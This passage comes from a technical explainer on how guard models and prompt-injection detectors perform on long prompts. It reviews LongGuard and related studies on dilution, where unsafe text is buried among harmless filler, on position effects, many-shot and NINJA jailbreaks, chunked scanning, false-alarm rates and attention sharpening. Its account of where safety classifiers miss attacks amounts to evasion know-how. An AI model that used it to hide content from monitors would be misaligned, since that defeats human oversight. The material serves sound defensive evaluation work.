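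That percentage is less precise than it looks because the two AUROC values come from different sets of conversations. Cutting to six turns excludes every attack that succeeded early, and those attacks may have had a different shape. The fall from 0.991 to 0.70 is stronger evidence than the exact split.

In the third experiment, they checked whether the remaining signal appears early enough to act on. They removed turns from the end of the six-turn conversations and retrained the classifiers on what was left. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 4 on the same text.

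| Turns kept | AUROC, path features | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Some attacks succeeded on the sixth turn, so the full six turns could include the harmful answer itself. The path features still did better than chance with only two turns, which can't include that answer, so they weren't just detecting it. But an AUROC of 0.61 is far too weak for a detector that blocks people.

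The comparison with Llama Guard is weak evidence of how well that model separates attacks from harmless chats, because every conversation in the data was an attack and the task was to predict which ones would succeed. A guard model that recognised all of them as attacks from the first message would also score 0.5.

In the Crescendo data, the short conversations were the successful attacks, but many-shot jailbreaks generally become more dangerous as they get longer. A detector that had learned to associate short conversations with successful attacks would fail on many-shot jailbreaks.

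The measured performance of a many-shot detector depends heavily on the harmless prompts in the test set. Of 1,000 harmless prompts, for example, 990 might be one-line questions and ten might be sets of worked examples with as many exchanges as the attacks. A detector that only counts exchanges can then catch every attack with a false positive rate of 1%, and its AUROC is 0.995. If the test set's only harmless prompts are the ten sets of worked examples, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

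Ozmen and Majumdar recommend that researchers report results both with and without equalising length. For a many-shot detector, equalising length means pairing each attack with a harmless prompt that has the same number of exchanges and about the same number of tokens. Singh's rule would fail this test on prompts with eight or more exchanges, because it would flag both the attack and the harmless prompt.

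## Fifteen guard models tested on long prompts

Unlike a rule that counts exchanges, a guard model can tell harmful examples from harmless ones because it classifies their content. But developers train and test most guard models on short text. In *LongGuard*, Ziyang Chen, Xing Wu and Songlin Hu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences measured how these models perform on long text. Most of them missed a short unsafe passage when enough harmless text surrounded it. They did better on many-shot jailbreaks, but four of the six models tested on these attacks missed about nine in ten of the longest ones.

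### One short sample in a long text

Chen, Wu and Hu took short samples, already labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 public safety test sets. Each sample was either a prompt to a chatbot or a chatbot's response. They surrounded each one with neutral text from English Wikipedia to make texts of 256 words, 512 words and so on, doubling up to 32,768. The added text is harmless, so a guard model should give the same verdict at every length. A 100-word sample makes up 39% of the shortest text and 0.3% of the longest.

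They placed the samples at the start, at the end or at one of three points between, and used both random Wikipedia passages and passages on a related topic as filler. To keep risky content out of the filler, they ran several guard models over every passage and dropped any that at least one model marked unsafe. The test has 17,600 unsafe texts and 12,800 safe ones.

A guard model could fail on these texts because the unsafe part is a small share of the whole (dilution), or because the model handles long text badly regardless of content. To separate the two causes, Chen, Wu and Hu built a control set of 8,800 texts in which the unsafe sample repeats to fill the whole length, so the unsafe share stays at 100% however long the text is.

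The fifteen entries in the results come from 13 models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard each appear twice because they have a third label, "controversial", which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode treats as safe.

### How far recall fell

With Wikipedia filler, mean recall on the unsafe samples fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. These averages cover the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

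| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.6% | 68.7% | 18.4% |
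| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| Nemotron Reasoning | 77.2% | 23.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Scores on short text were a poor guide to scores on long text. WildGuard caught slightly more unsafe samples than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words, but only about a sixth as many at 4,096 words. An operator comparing the two on a standard short test could easily choose WildGuard, even though it performs much worse on long text.

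Some models may have lost recall because the prompts exceeded their context windows. Google's ShieldGemma has a window of 8,000 tokens, according to LLM Reference's *ShieldGemma 9B*, and its recall was zero at 16,384 words and above. But it had already lost most of its recall at 4,096 words, which is roughly 5,500 tokens in English and fits in that window.

The type of filler made some difference. In a smaller test with 800 samples and six of the guard models, Chen, Wu and Hu replaced the English Wikipedia text with real chatbot conversations, code or Chinese Wikipedia text.

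| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% |

An unsafe passage was therefore hardest to find in a long chat log, one of the harmless inputs that most resemble a many-shot prompt.

### Dilution or length

In the control, where the unsafe sample filled the whole text, mean recall fell 17.9 percentage points, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 50.9 points in the main test. If the control captures the whole effect of length, dilution accounts for the other 33 points, or about two-thirds of the loss in the main test.

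The split is approximate because repeating a harmful passage hundreds of times probably also makes it more conspicuous, which could offset some of the effect of length and make dilution look more important than it is. A second comparison avoids this problem by grouping the texts with filler by the unsafe sample's share of the words. Among prompts, recall was 73.7% when the sample made up at least half of the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. But the texts with the smallest shares are also the longest, so this comparison alone can't separate dilution from length.

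Dilution also affects general-purpose models. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models a numbered list of sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall fell as the list grew. Precision also fell, but it would have fallen even if the models had judged each sentence as accurately as before, because harmful sentences became rarer. The models still estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well, but they became worse at identifying them.

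A smaller amount of added text can also change a guard model's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as a search-based chatbot might, and compared the verdicts of five guard models with and without the passages. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases.

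She and her colleagues disagree with *LongGuard* about the cause. They doubt that length is the main reason, because in their test one passage had most of the effect and further passages added little. The results may differ because they tested shorter prompts. Their maximum of ten passages comes to perhaps 2,000 words, and in *LongGuard* more than half of Llama Guard 3's total decline had also occurred by 1,024 words. Her team's prompts also followed a standard template for combining a request with retrieved documents, which may have made the request easier to find than a passage buried in continuous text.

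The two teams also differ on whether related filler does more harm than random filler. Chen, Wu and Hu found recall 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with related text, and suggest that text on the same topic keeps the model sensitive to risk. She and colleagues found that related text tended to change more verdicts, though the effect varied by model and was reversed for Llama Guard 4. A changed verdict can be a correction or a mistake, so more changes need not mean lower recall. Both effects are small compared with the loss from adding any filler.

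Similar failures appear in related tasks. Zhang and Wan report in *RST-Guarder* that guard models become less accurate on long responses. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document a model reads. It found that the detectors had either a high false positive rate or a high false negative rate on long documents.

### Where the unsafe text sits

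Guard models detected unsafe text more often at the edges of a prompt than in the middle. Chen, Wu and Hu found that at 256 words, recall was 6.7 percentage points higher for samples at the two ends than for samples at the three middle positions. At 16,384 words, the gap was 30.9 points. The size of the gap varied widely between models. It averaged 44 points for Nemotron Reasoning at 8,192 and 16,384 words, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard were among the least sensitive to position.

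Mean recall for unsafe samples at the very end of a prompt fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768. The final request of a many-shot jailbreak sits in this position, which should make it easier to find, but the advantage did not last at the longest setting. Some of the drop may come from outputs that could not be read as a verdict, which also became more common at that length.

Harmful text at the end of shorter inputs was not always easy to detect either. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that, in lists of about 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 was best at spotting harmful sentences in the first third and worst in the last third. In *LongGuard*, guard models that checked a chatbot's response rather than a user's prompt also did best when the unsafe text came first.

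### How dilution changes the verdict

A guard model's verdict is the word it predicts will come next after the text, such as "safe" or "unsafe". It makes this prediction using attention, which determines how much information the current position takes from each earlier token. Many components called attention heads do this in parallel. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so more attention to one part of the text leaves less for the rest.

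Suppose an unsafe sample has m tokens and the filler has n. If a head gives each unsafe token σ times as much attention as each filler token, and we ignore the fixed instructions in the guard model's template, the sample receives this share of the head's attention:

A = mσ / (mσ + n)

For example, suppose m = 100 and σ = 100 (invented values). The sample gets 98.5% of the attention with 156 filler tokens and 23.4% with 32,668, even though the head still gives each unsafe token 100 times the weight of a filler token. The text is 128 times longer, but the sample's share of attention is only 4.2 times smaller. If the sample fills the whole text, n is zero and its share does not fall as the text gets longer.

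Chen, Wu and Hu measured this attention in six guard models at the point where each model begins its verdict, averaging it over all heads and layers. Between 256 and 32,768 words, attention on the unsafe sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. Most of the lost attention went to the filler. In the control, attention on the unsafe text rose slightly.

They then measured the margin between the model's scores for the two possible verdicts:

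margin = score("unsafe") − score("safe")

A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only options, a margin of 2 gives "unsafe" a probability of 88%, and a margin of −1 gives it 27%. As the filler grew, the average margin on unsafe samples shrank in all six models. In several of them, the margin fell below zero for some samples, so the verdict changed to "safe". The control showed no such general decline.

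After the researchers controlled for length, attention still correlated with margin (0.65), and margin with recall (0.83), across 48 combinations of model and length. These correlations support the proposed mechanism but don't prove it, as *LongGuard* acknowledges. The 48 points come from only six models, so they are not independent.

Chen, Wu and Hu tested the cause more directly by masking parts of texts 8,192 to 32,768 words long and measuring how often the guard models still returned "unsafe".

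| Text visible to the guard model | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Full text | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe sample | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random filler, without the sample | 24.0% |

Hiding the filler raised recall by more than 22 points. Recall fell when the visible part was filler, so shortening the visible text was not enough to improve recall. The filler lowered recall by drawing attention away from the unsafe sample.

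The 24.0% is odd because no unsafe passage was visible to those models, so they should have flagged almost nothing. Masking may produce an input so unusual that guard models flag it almost at random. If so, some of the 70.2% may also be correct only by chance. The 47.8% is about ten points higher than the main results imply for these six models at these lengths, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

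In each model, 5% of the attention heads supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention to unsafe text. Chen, Wu and Hu selected the 5% that most consistently attended to unsafe text over filler and multiplied their attention to the sample by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, whereas doing the same to randomly chosen heads lowered it slightly. Strengthening the selected heads still recovered much less recall than hiding the filler did. Splitting a prompt into pieces removes most of the filler around an unsafe passage, even when the passage's location is unknown. Filler can also dilute the signal in a probe that averages activations over a whole prompt.

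### False alarms and unreadable verdicts

Across the fifteen entries, the mean false positive rate on safe samples barely changed with length, falling from 13.3% at 256 words to 12.0% at 32,768. The text of *LongGuard* gives the change in recall on safe samples as −1.30 points, but the figures in its table average +1.30.

The average change is small because two large changes in opposite directions offset each other. At the longest setting, four models often produced outputs that did not follow their required format, so the researchers could not extract a verdict. They counted each of these outputs as an error, which meant a false alarm if the sample was safe.

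| Guard model | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 words | False positive rate, 256 words | False positive rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 39.7% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 36.0% | 13.7% | 45.9% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 6.5% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Average of the other 11 entries | under 0.3% | 13.0% | 5.1% |

The other eleven entries raised fewer false alarms on longer text. The same effect appeared with 1,569 harmless requests written to look harmful. Adding Wikipedia passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. Harmless filler seems to push guard models towards "safe" whatever the sample contains, much as raising the threshold for flagging would.

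A lower threshold would recover only part of the lost recall, because long text also makes safe and unsafe samples harder to separate. Llama Guard 3 caught 66.1% of unsafe samples and wrongly flagged 7.9% of safe ones at 256 words, but caught 14.5% and wrongly flagged 1.8% at 32,768 words. If its scores for safe and unsafe samples follow normal distributions with equal variance, as in the earlier calculation of d′, its AUROC fell from about 0.90 to 0.77.

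The models that kept the most recall on long text also tended to flag more safe samples. PolyGuard had the second-highest recall at 32,768 words, but it flagged 32.8% of safe samples at 256 words and 22.2% at 32,768. Qwen3Guard-Gen has the same trade-off between its strict and loose modes. At 256 words, switching from strict to loose cut its false positive rate from 15.3% to 3.6%, but also cut its recall from 87.9% to 56.5%.

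Operators have to decide what to do when a guard model's output is unreadable. Mozilla.ai's documentation for running WildGuard describes a wrapper that fails closed, meaning it treats a prompt as unsafe if the model's verdict is missing. This prevents a formatting failure from letting an attack through, but it also makes the service refuse a harmless prompt whenever the formatting fails.

*LongGuard* counts an unreadable output as a miss on an unsafe sample and as a false alarm on a safe one, so no real service would have both of the error rates it reports for WildGuard at the longest setting. If unreadable outputs are about equally common on safe and unsafe samples, a service that blocks samples with unreadable outputs would catch roughly 40% of the unsafe samples and block 43% of the safe ones, which is no better than blocking at random. A service that lets them through would have few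 false alarms but would catch almost nothing.

These false positive rates don't predict what ordinary users would experience. Some of the safe samples come from test sets of harmless requests written to look harmful, which raises the rate. The filler lowers it, because the researchers removed every passage that one of their filtering models marked unsafe. Real codebases and chat logs aren't filtered this way, so they could cause false positives that this test excludes.

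### Results on many-shot jailbreaks

Chen, Wu and Hu also ran six of the guard models on 320 many-shot jailbreaks. The prompts used 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and averaged about 26,000 words. For comparison, the researchers used the same 80 requests in 960 NINJA attacks, which hide one harmful request in long harmless text. Those prompts averaged about 4,600 words.

| Guard model | Recall, many-shot | Recall, NINJA |
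|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 100% | 92.5% |
| PolyGuard | 99.7% | 75.7% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 80.6% | 53.5% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 75.6% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 10.6% | 72.7% |

Five of the six models caught a larger share of the many-shot attacks, although those prompts were nearly six times as long, because the harmful content in them was less diluted. The paragraphs added in a NINJA attack are harmless and lower the harmful share of the text, whereas each example added to a many-shot jailbreak is a harmful exchange, so the harmful share stays roughly constant. A many-shot prompt is therefore more like the control, in which the unsafe sample filled the whole text, than like a single passage hidden in Wikipedia articles.

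Recall still fell with length. The six models averaged 93.3% on prompts of around 4,000 words and 39.4% on the longest group, which *LongGuard* labels 64k although its longest prompt has 58,004 words. The 39.4% average does not represent a typical model. Qwen3Guard caught all 320 prompts and PolyGuard missed only one, so both must have caught nearly everything in the longest group. The other four must therefore have averaged only about 10% on that group.

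Llama Guard 3 and the two Nemotron models nevertheless caught at least 75% of the full set, so their recall must have been high on the shorter prompts and fallen sharply on the longest ones. This looks more like a limit on the length these models can handle than like dilution, which sets in gradually. An operator could look for such a limit by testing a guard model on attacks at every length the service accepts.

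YuFeng-XGuard failed for a different reason. It produced unreadable outputs for 282 of the 320 many-shot prompts (88.1%). *LongGuard* attributes this to the examples disrupting the model's output format. Guard models can also learn in context, so this one may have continued the pattern of the examples instead of giving a verdict. Only 0.18% of its outputs were unreadable with 32,768 words of mostly Wikipedia text, so length was not the problem. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 34 of the 38 attacks for which it returned a readable verdict.

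A service that treated unreadable outputs as unsafe would have caught 316 of the 320 attacks with this model, but it could also block harmless prompts. If a prompt contains hundreds of correctly labelled customer emails, the guard model might continue the pattern and return an email category instead of a verdict. The service would then block the prompt because of its form, as a rule that counts exchanges would.

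The many-shot test can't show how often this would happen, because all 320 prompts were attacks. It also provides no false positive rate to compare with the near-perfect recall of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. Both models may have recognised the harmful content of the examples, or they may also flag many harmless prompts with the same structure. Running them on matched harmless prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

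## Scanning a long prompt in pieces

A guard model that misses a harmful passage among 32,000 words may well catch it among 128. An operator can therefore split a long prompt into short pieces, have the guard model check each one, and block the whole prompt if any piece is flagged. In *LongGuard*, this method, called chunked detection, raised the mean recall of six guard models on many-shot jailbreaks from 73.6% to 100%. But each piece is another chance for a false alarm. On the longest harmless texts, splitting raised the mean false positive rate from about 16% to between 35% and 75%, depending on piece size.

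### How much a detector can read at once

Some detectors can only scan a long prompt in pieces. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections and can read at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

Commercial services also limit input length. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a 10,000-character limit for Prompt Shields, a filter for attacks on language models. That page describes an early preview, but the software vendor TrueFoundry documents the same limit and warns that longer prompts fail unless they are split into chunks.

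According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the jailbreak filter in its Model Armor service handled up to 10,000 tokens from July 2025. In August 2026, Google Cloud announced support for up to 65,536 tokens.

| Detector | Longest text in one check | Pieces for a 70,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | 137 |
| Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters, about 2,500 tokens | 28 |
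| Model Armor | 65,536 tokens | 2 |

Even the largest of these windows is slightly too small for the longest attacks that Anil and colleagues tested in 2024. If a prompt exceeds Model Armor's limit and the filter finds no match, Google Cloud returns a code meaning that it skipped the check. The operator must then decide whether to block the prompt, let it through or split it, a similar decision to the one required when a guard model returns an unreadable verdict.

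Some operators leave the splitting to a gateway, which is software that passes requests on to a model. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes how the AISIX gateway splits any text longer than 10,000 characters and checks each chunk in a separate call to Microsoft's service. By default, the gateway blocks the request if the service fails or times out.

### The rule that one piece condemns the whole

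Chen, Wu and Hu used the simplest version of chunked detection. They cut a prompt of L words into pieces of W words that do not overlap, which gives

n = ⌈L / W⌉

pieces, where the brackets mean rounding up. They ran the guard model on each piece separately and counted the prompt as unsafe if at least one piece came back unsafe. They tried pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words.

Splitting a prompt reverses the dilution that took away much of these models' recall. A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word prompt, but 78% of a 128-word piece that contains all of it. A boundary often cuts through the passage, though. One piece still contains at least half of the passage, which makes up at least 39% of that piece, but the half may look less harmful than the whole. Overlapping the pieces reduces this problem. If 128-word pieces start every 64 words, any passage of up to 65 words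 falls entirely within one of them, but the detector has twice as much text to read. Google's probes for Gemini similarly use sliding windows over the model's activations.

A detector that scans a prompt in pieces has many chances to catch a many-shot jailbreak, because nearly every piece contains part of a harmful exchange. Suppose the detector catches each harmful piece with probability r, independently of the others. With k harmful pieces, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − r)^k. If r is 10% and k is 50, the detector would catch the attack 99.5% of the time.

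Splitting may also stop the examples from interfering with the guard model. In the tests by Anil and colleagues, an example took up roughly 300 tokens, so a 128-word piece would hold less than one, leaving the guard model no pattern to continue. YuFeng-XGuard gave unreadable outputs on 88% of whole many-shot prompts, but it caught all 320 in *LongGuard* once the researchers split them.

### How false alarms accumulate

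The same rule works against harmless prompts. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, it passes the piece with probability 1 − p. A prompt of n harmless pieces gets through only if the detector passes all of them. If its errors on different pieces are independent, that happens with probability (1 − p)^n, so

false positive rate for the whole prompt = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When n times p is small, this is close to np. A 32,000-word prompt has 250 pieces of 128 words.

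| False positive rate per piece | Whole prompt (1 piece) | 4,000-word pieces (8) | 500-word pieces (64) | 128-word pieces (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

The table uses the same p for every piece size, although a detector may well flag a harmless 4,000-word piece more or less often than a harmless 128-word one.

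In the earlier example with 1,000,000 long prompts and 100 attacks, a detector with p = 0.1% and 250 pieces per prompt would stop about 221,000 harmless prompts. To stop only 0.01% of harmless prompts, the rate at which about half the alarms would be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless piece in 2.5 million. By the rule of three, a tester would have to run it on about 7.5 million harmless pieces without a false alarm to show that it meets this limit.

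Technical failures accumulate in the same way. If a gateway blocks a prompt whenever one of its calls fails, and each call fails 0.1% of the time, a harmless prompt that needs 28 calls has a 2.8% chance of being blocked because a call failed.

### When errors are correlated

Pieces of one prompt share a topic, a style and an author, so a detector that wrongly flags one of them is more likely to flag the others. Let q be the false positive rate per piece for a particular prompt, and suppose errors are independent within that prompt. The rate across all prompts is then

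1 − E[(1 − q)^n]

where E is the average over prompts. For a given average q, any variation between prompts makes this rate lower than the independent formula predicts.

Suppose 99% of harmless prompts never trigger the detector, while in the remaining 1% each piece has a 10% chance of triggering it. The average rate per piece is 0.1%, as in the second row of the table. With 250 pieces, the detector flags almost every prompt in the sensitive 1% and none of the others, so the false positive rate is about 1% instead of 22%.

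The service blocks fewer users in this case, but it blocks the same ones each time. A hospital summarising its chat logs, or a security company working on code for testing attacks, might never get a long prompt accepted.

*LongGuard*'s measurements show how far off the independent formula can be. For 128-word pieces, the six guard models had these mean false positive rates on the main test set, in which Wikipedia text surrounds a short safe sample.

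| Length of text | Pieces | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 2 | 17.8% |
| 1,024 words | 8 | 24.9% |
| 4,096 words | 32 | 35.2% |
| 16,384 words | 128 | 48.9% |
| 32,768 words | 256 | 57.7% |

Between two and eight pieces, each added piece triggered alarms on about 1.5% of the texts not yet flagged. If every further piece had independently triggered alarms at that rate, the detectors would have flagged 98% of the longest texts. They flagged 57.7%, and the implied rate between 128 and 256 pieces was only 0.15% per piece. Part of this slowdown comes from averaging six guard models, because the more sensitive ones soon flag most texts and can add few new alarms. The rest probably comes from differences between the texts.

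The rise is surprising because Chen, Wu and Hu had already filtered the Wikipedia text to remove false alarms. But they filtered it in passages of up to 2,048 characters, perhaps 330 words, and the later splits cut across those passages. A sentence about a poisoning or a battle may look more harmful without the sentences around it.

### What the gain in F1 means

The main score in *LongGuard* is F1, which combines precision P and recall R with equal weight:

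F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Splitting texts of 32,768 words into chunks raised the mean F1 of the six guard models from 40.2% to about 78%. The table shows F1 alongside the false positive rate, which the paper reports separately in an appendix. The recall figures for split texts are estimates calculated from the other two columns, and the last row shows the result of flagging every text.

| Size of pieces | F1 | False positive rate | Recall |
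|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 40.2% | 15.8% | 29% |
| 512 words | 77.5% | 34.9% | about 79% |
| 256 words | 78.1% | 45.4% | about 85% |
| 128 words | 77.4% | 57.7% | about 90% |
| 64 words | 76.1% | 75.5% | about 95% |
| Flag everything | 73.3% | 100% | 100% |

F1 barely changes across the four piece sizes, but the false positive rate more than doubles. Unsafe samples make up 58% of the test set, so precision stays fairly high even when a detector flags most of the harmless texts. Flagging every text gives an F1 of 73.3%, less than five points below the best result.

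The results suggest that splitting texts into pieces helps guard models tell unsafe texts from safe ones, but also makes them more likely to flag text in general. If scores for safe and unsafe texts follow normal curves with equal spread, as in the earlier calculations, the AUROC is about 0.62 for whole texts and about 0.79 for 256-word pieces. These values are rough because they come from averages over six models.

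For an operator, the second effect may matter more. If the rates for 256-word pieces held in the example with 100 attacks among 1,000,000 long prompts, the detector would catch 85 attacks and block about 454,000 harmless prompts. F1 would fall from 78% to about 0.04% at the same error rates. Real false positive rates might be lower, since some of the safe samples in *LongGuard*'s test were written to look harmful, but they would have to be thousands of times lower for half the alarms to be correct.

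For almost any service where attacks are rare, 512-word pieces are a better choice than the 256-word pieces that maximise F1 at this length. Their F1 is 0.6 points lower, but they flag ten percentage points fewer harmless texts.

Chunking did not help on the shortest texts, which were 256 words long. Whole texts scored 82.7%, and split texts scored between 81.5% and 81.9%. Splitting did not cause all of this small loss, because a 256-word piece of a 256-word text is the whole text, and it still scored a point lower than the unsplit version.

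### What 100% recall on many-shot attacks shows

In *LongGuard*, all six guard models caught all 320 many-shot attacks after the prompts were split. This is the paper's most impressive result and the hardest to interpret. More than half of the rise in the mean, 14.9 of 26.4 points, came from YuFeng-XGuard, whose problem had been unreadable outputs. Llama Guard 3 and the two Nemotron models accounted for nearly all the rest.

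Chunking makes the lack of harmless prompts in the attack set matter more. The attacks averaged about 26,000 words, or 205 pieces of 128 words. A program that flagged 3% of pieces at random would block 99.8% of prompts of that length, whether they were attacks or harmless. The guard models almost certainly do better than that, since they had much lower false positive rates on Wikipedia text, but their perfect recall doesn't measure how much better.

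The *LongGuard* test most like ordinary long prompts is its smaller one, which used 800 samples with other kinds of filler. In each case, chunking raised the average F1 across all lengths.

| Filler | F1, guard model alone | F1, with chunking |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 47.0% | 71.0% |
| Code | 67.9% | 80.0% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 57.4% | 74.1% |

The researchers balanced these samples between safe and unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would score about 66.7%. On conversations, the chunked guard models beat that score by only about four points. The paper gives no false positive rates for this test.

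### Sharpening attention and routing by length

Chen, Wu and Hu also tried to counter dilution inside the guard model, without splitting the text. Their experiment with strengthened attention heads relied on knowing where the unsafe sample was, which an operator would not know. Attention sharpening acts on the same kind of heads but does not require the sample's location.

An attention head computes its weights from a score s_j for each token j. Sharpening first divides these scores by a temperature τ between 0 and 1:

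weight of token j ∝ exp(s_j / τ)

A head that originally gave an unsafe token σ times the weight of a filler token now gives it σ^(1/τ) times the weight. In the earlier example, a 100-word sample with σ = 100 received 23.4% of a head's attention among 32,668 filler tokens. With τ = 0.5, the ratio becomes 10,000 and the sample receives 96.8% of the attention.

Real guard models gained much less, because the researchers changed only 1%, 5% or 10% of the heads and the ratios vary. At 32,768 words, the best setting changed 10% of heads with a temperature (τ) of 0.5 and raised mean F1 from 40.2% to 56.2%. A temperature of 0.1 on the same heads gave 48.6%, and on the shortest texts it did worse than no sharpening.

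Because the best setting changed with length, the researchers added a routing table. For each guard model, the table lists the setting with the highest F1 at each length, separately for user prompts and chatbot responses. It can also specify no change. The guard model first reads the whole text. If it returns "unsafe", the system keeps that verdict. Otherwise, the system looks up the text's length in the table and applies the listed setting.

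The table shows the results of both methods with routing, averaged over the six guard models. The two sets of long responses are chatbot answers that the researchers padded with Wikipedia text.

| Test | Guard model alone | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot attacks, recall | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| NINJA attacks, recall | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Main test set, F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
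| Main test set, false positive rate | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Long responses, set 1, F1 | 51.8% | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Long responses, set 1, false positive rate | 26.3% | 31.5% | 20.4% |
| Long responses, set 2, F1 | 53.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| Long responses, set 2, false positive rate | 24.9% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| Tokens read, 256-word texts | 1× | 1.44× | 1.48× |
| Tokens read, 32,768-word texts | 1× | 2.94× | 1.76× |

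Chunking caught more attacks than sharpening but also raised more false alarms. Sharpening even lowered the false positive rate on both sets of long responses. The system never overturns an "unsafe" verdict from the first reading, so some of the original false alarms were probably unreadable outputs that the second reading replaced with proper verdicts.

Most of the extra tokens come from reading the text twice. Chunking also repeats the guard model's instructions for every piece, so it can need nearly three times as many tokens. The extra computation is somewhat less than the token count suggests, because attention compares each token with the earlier ones, and short pieces need far fewer comparisons than one long text. The guard model can also process the pieces in parallel. Sharpening takes less computation on long texts but requires access to the guard model's internals, so an operator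 who rents a closed service can only use chunking.

Routing itself contributed little. Across all five tests, the mean score was 61.8% for the guard models alone, 82.2% with one fixed chunk size for every text, and 83.6% with the full routing system. Two strong guard models hardly benefited from chunking, even with routing. Averaged over the five tests, Qwen3Guard gained 1.75 points and PolyGuard lost 0.08. An operator who already runs one of these models would use more computation, and possibly get more false alarms, for almost no improvement in score.

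### Whole and split documents in LongPIBench

*LongPIBench* provides some of the evidence on ordinary text that *LongGuard* lacks. It tests detectors for hidden instructions (prompt injection), so its detection rates don't apply to many-shot jailbreaks. Its false positive rates are more relevant because they come from complete documents of the kind people give to language models. The real documents are rejected papers from a machine learning conference, résumés, email threads from Enron, and code changes from GitHub.

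The researchers ran nine detectors on the whole documents. Two of them, one based on the language model DistilBERT and another called known-answer detection, flagged every clean document. Two others flagged no documents, clean or attacked. The table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate for the other five on real documents.

| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code |
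|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 53% / 9% | 27% / 0% | 31% / 50% | 17% / 30% |
| DataSentinel | 100% / 0% | 94% / 0% | 85% / 7% | 63% / 0% |
| PIShield | 0% / 42% | 0% / 74% | 0% / 67% | 0% / 18% |
| Prompt Guard | 2% / 56% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 45% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 68% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 46% / 0% |

The first version of Meta's detector missed at least a third of the attacks in every category, while the second missed none but flagged about half or more of the clean documents. Results on 400 synthetic documents were much the same. PIShield did best on code, where it caught 82% of the attacks without a false alarm. It also flagged none of the 100 clean papers in the test, but with a sample of that size, its actual false positive rate on papers could still be as high as 3%.

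The researchers then split the documents into segments and, as in *LongGuard*, flagged a document if any of its segments was flagged. Smaller segments reduced the share of missed attacks for most detectors but substantially increased false alarms, while larger segments had the opposite effect. The researchers plotted these rates for a range of segment sizes but did not tabulate them, and concluded that no detector balanced missed attacks and false alarms well at any size.

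This result is more pessimistic than *LongGuard*'s, and much of the difference comes from the detectors. If a detector flags segments at least as readily as whole documents, the rule can add alarms but not remove them, so it offers little to a detector like DataSentinel that already flags nearly everything. PIShield and the first Prompt Guard had room to improve because, on whole documents, they missed many attacks and raised few false alarms. For these two, segment size works much like a threshold, and an operator would have to tune it on harmless documents from their own users.

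### Larger pieces and more than one alarm

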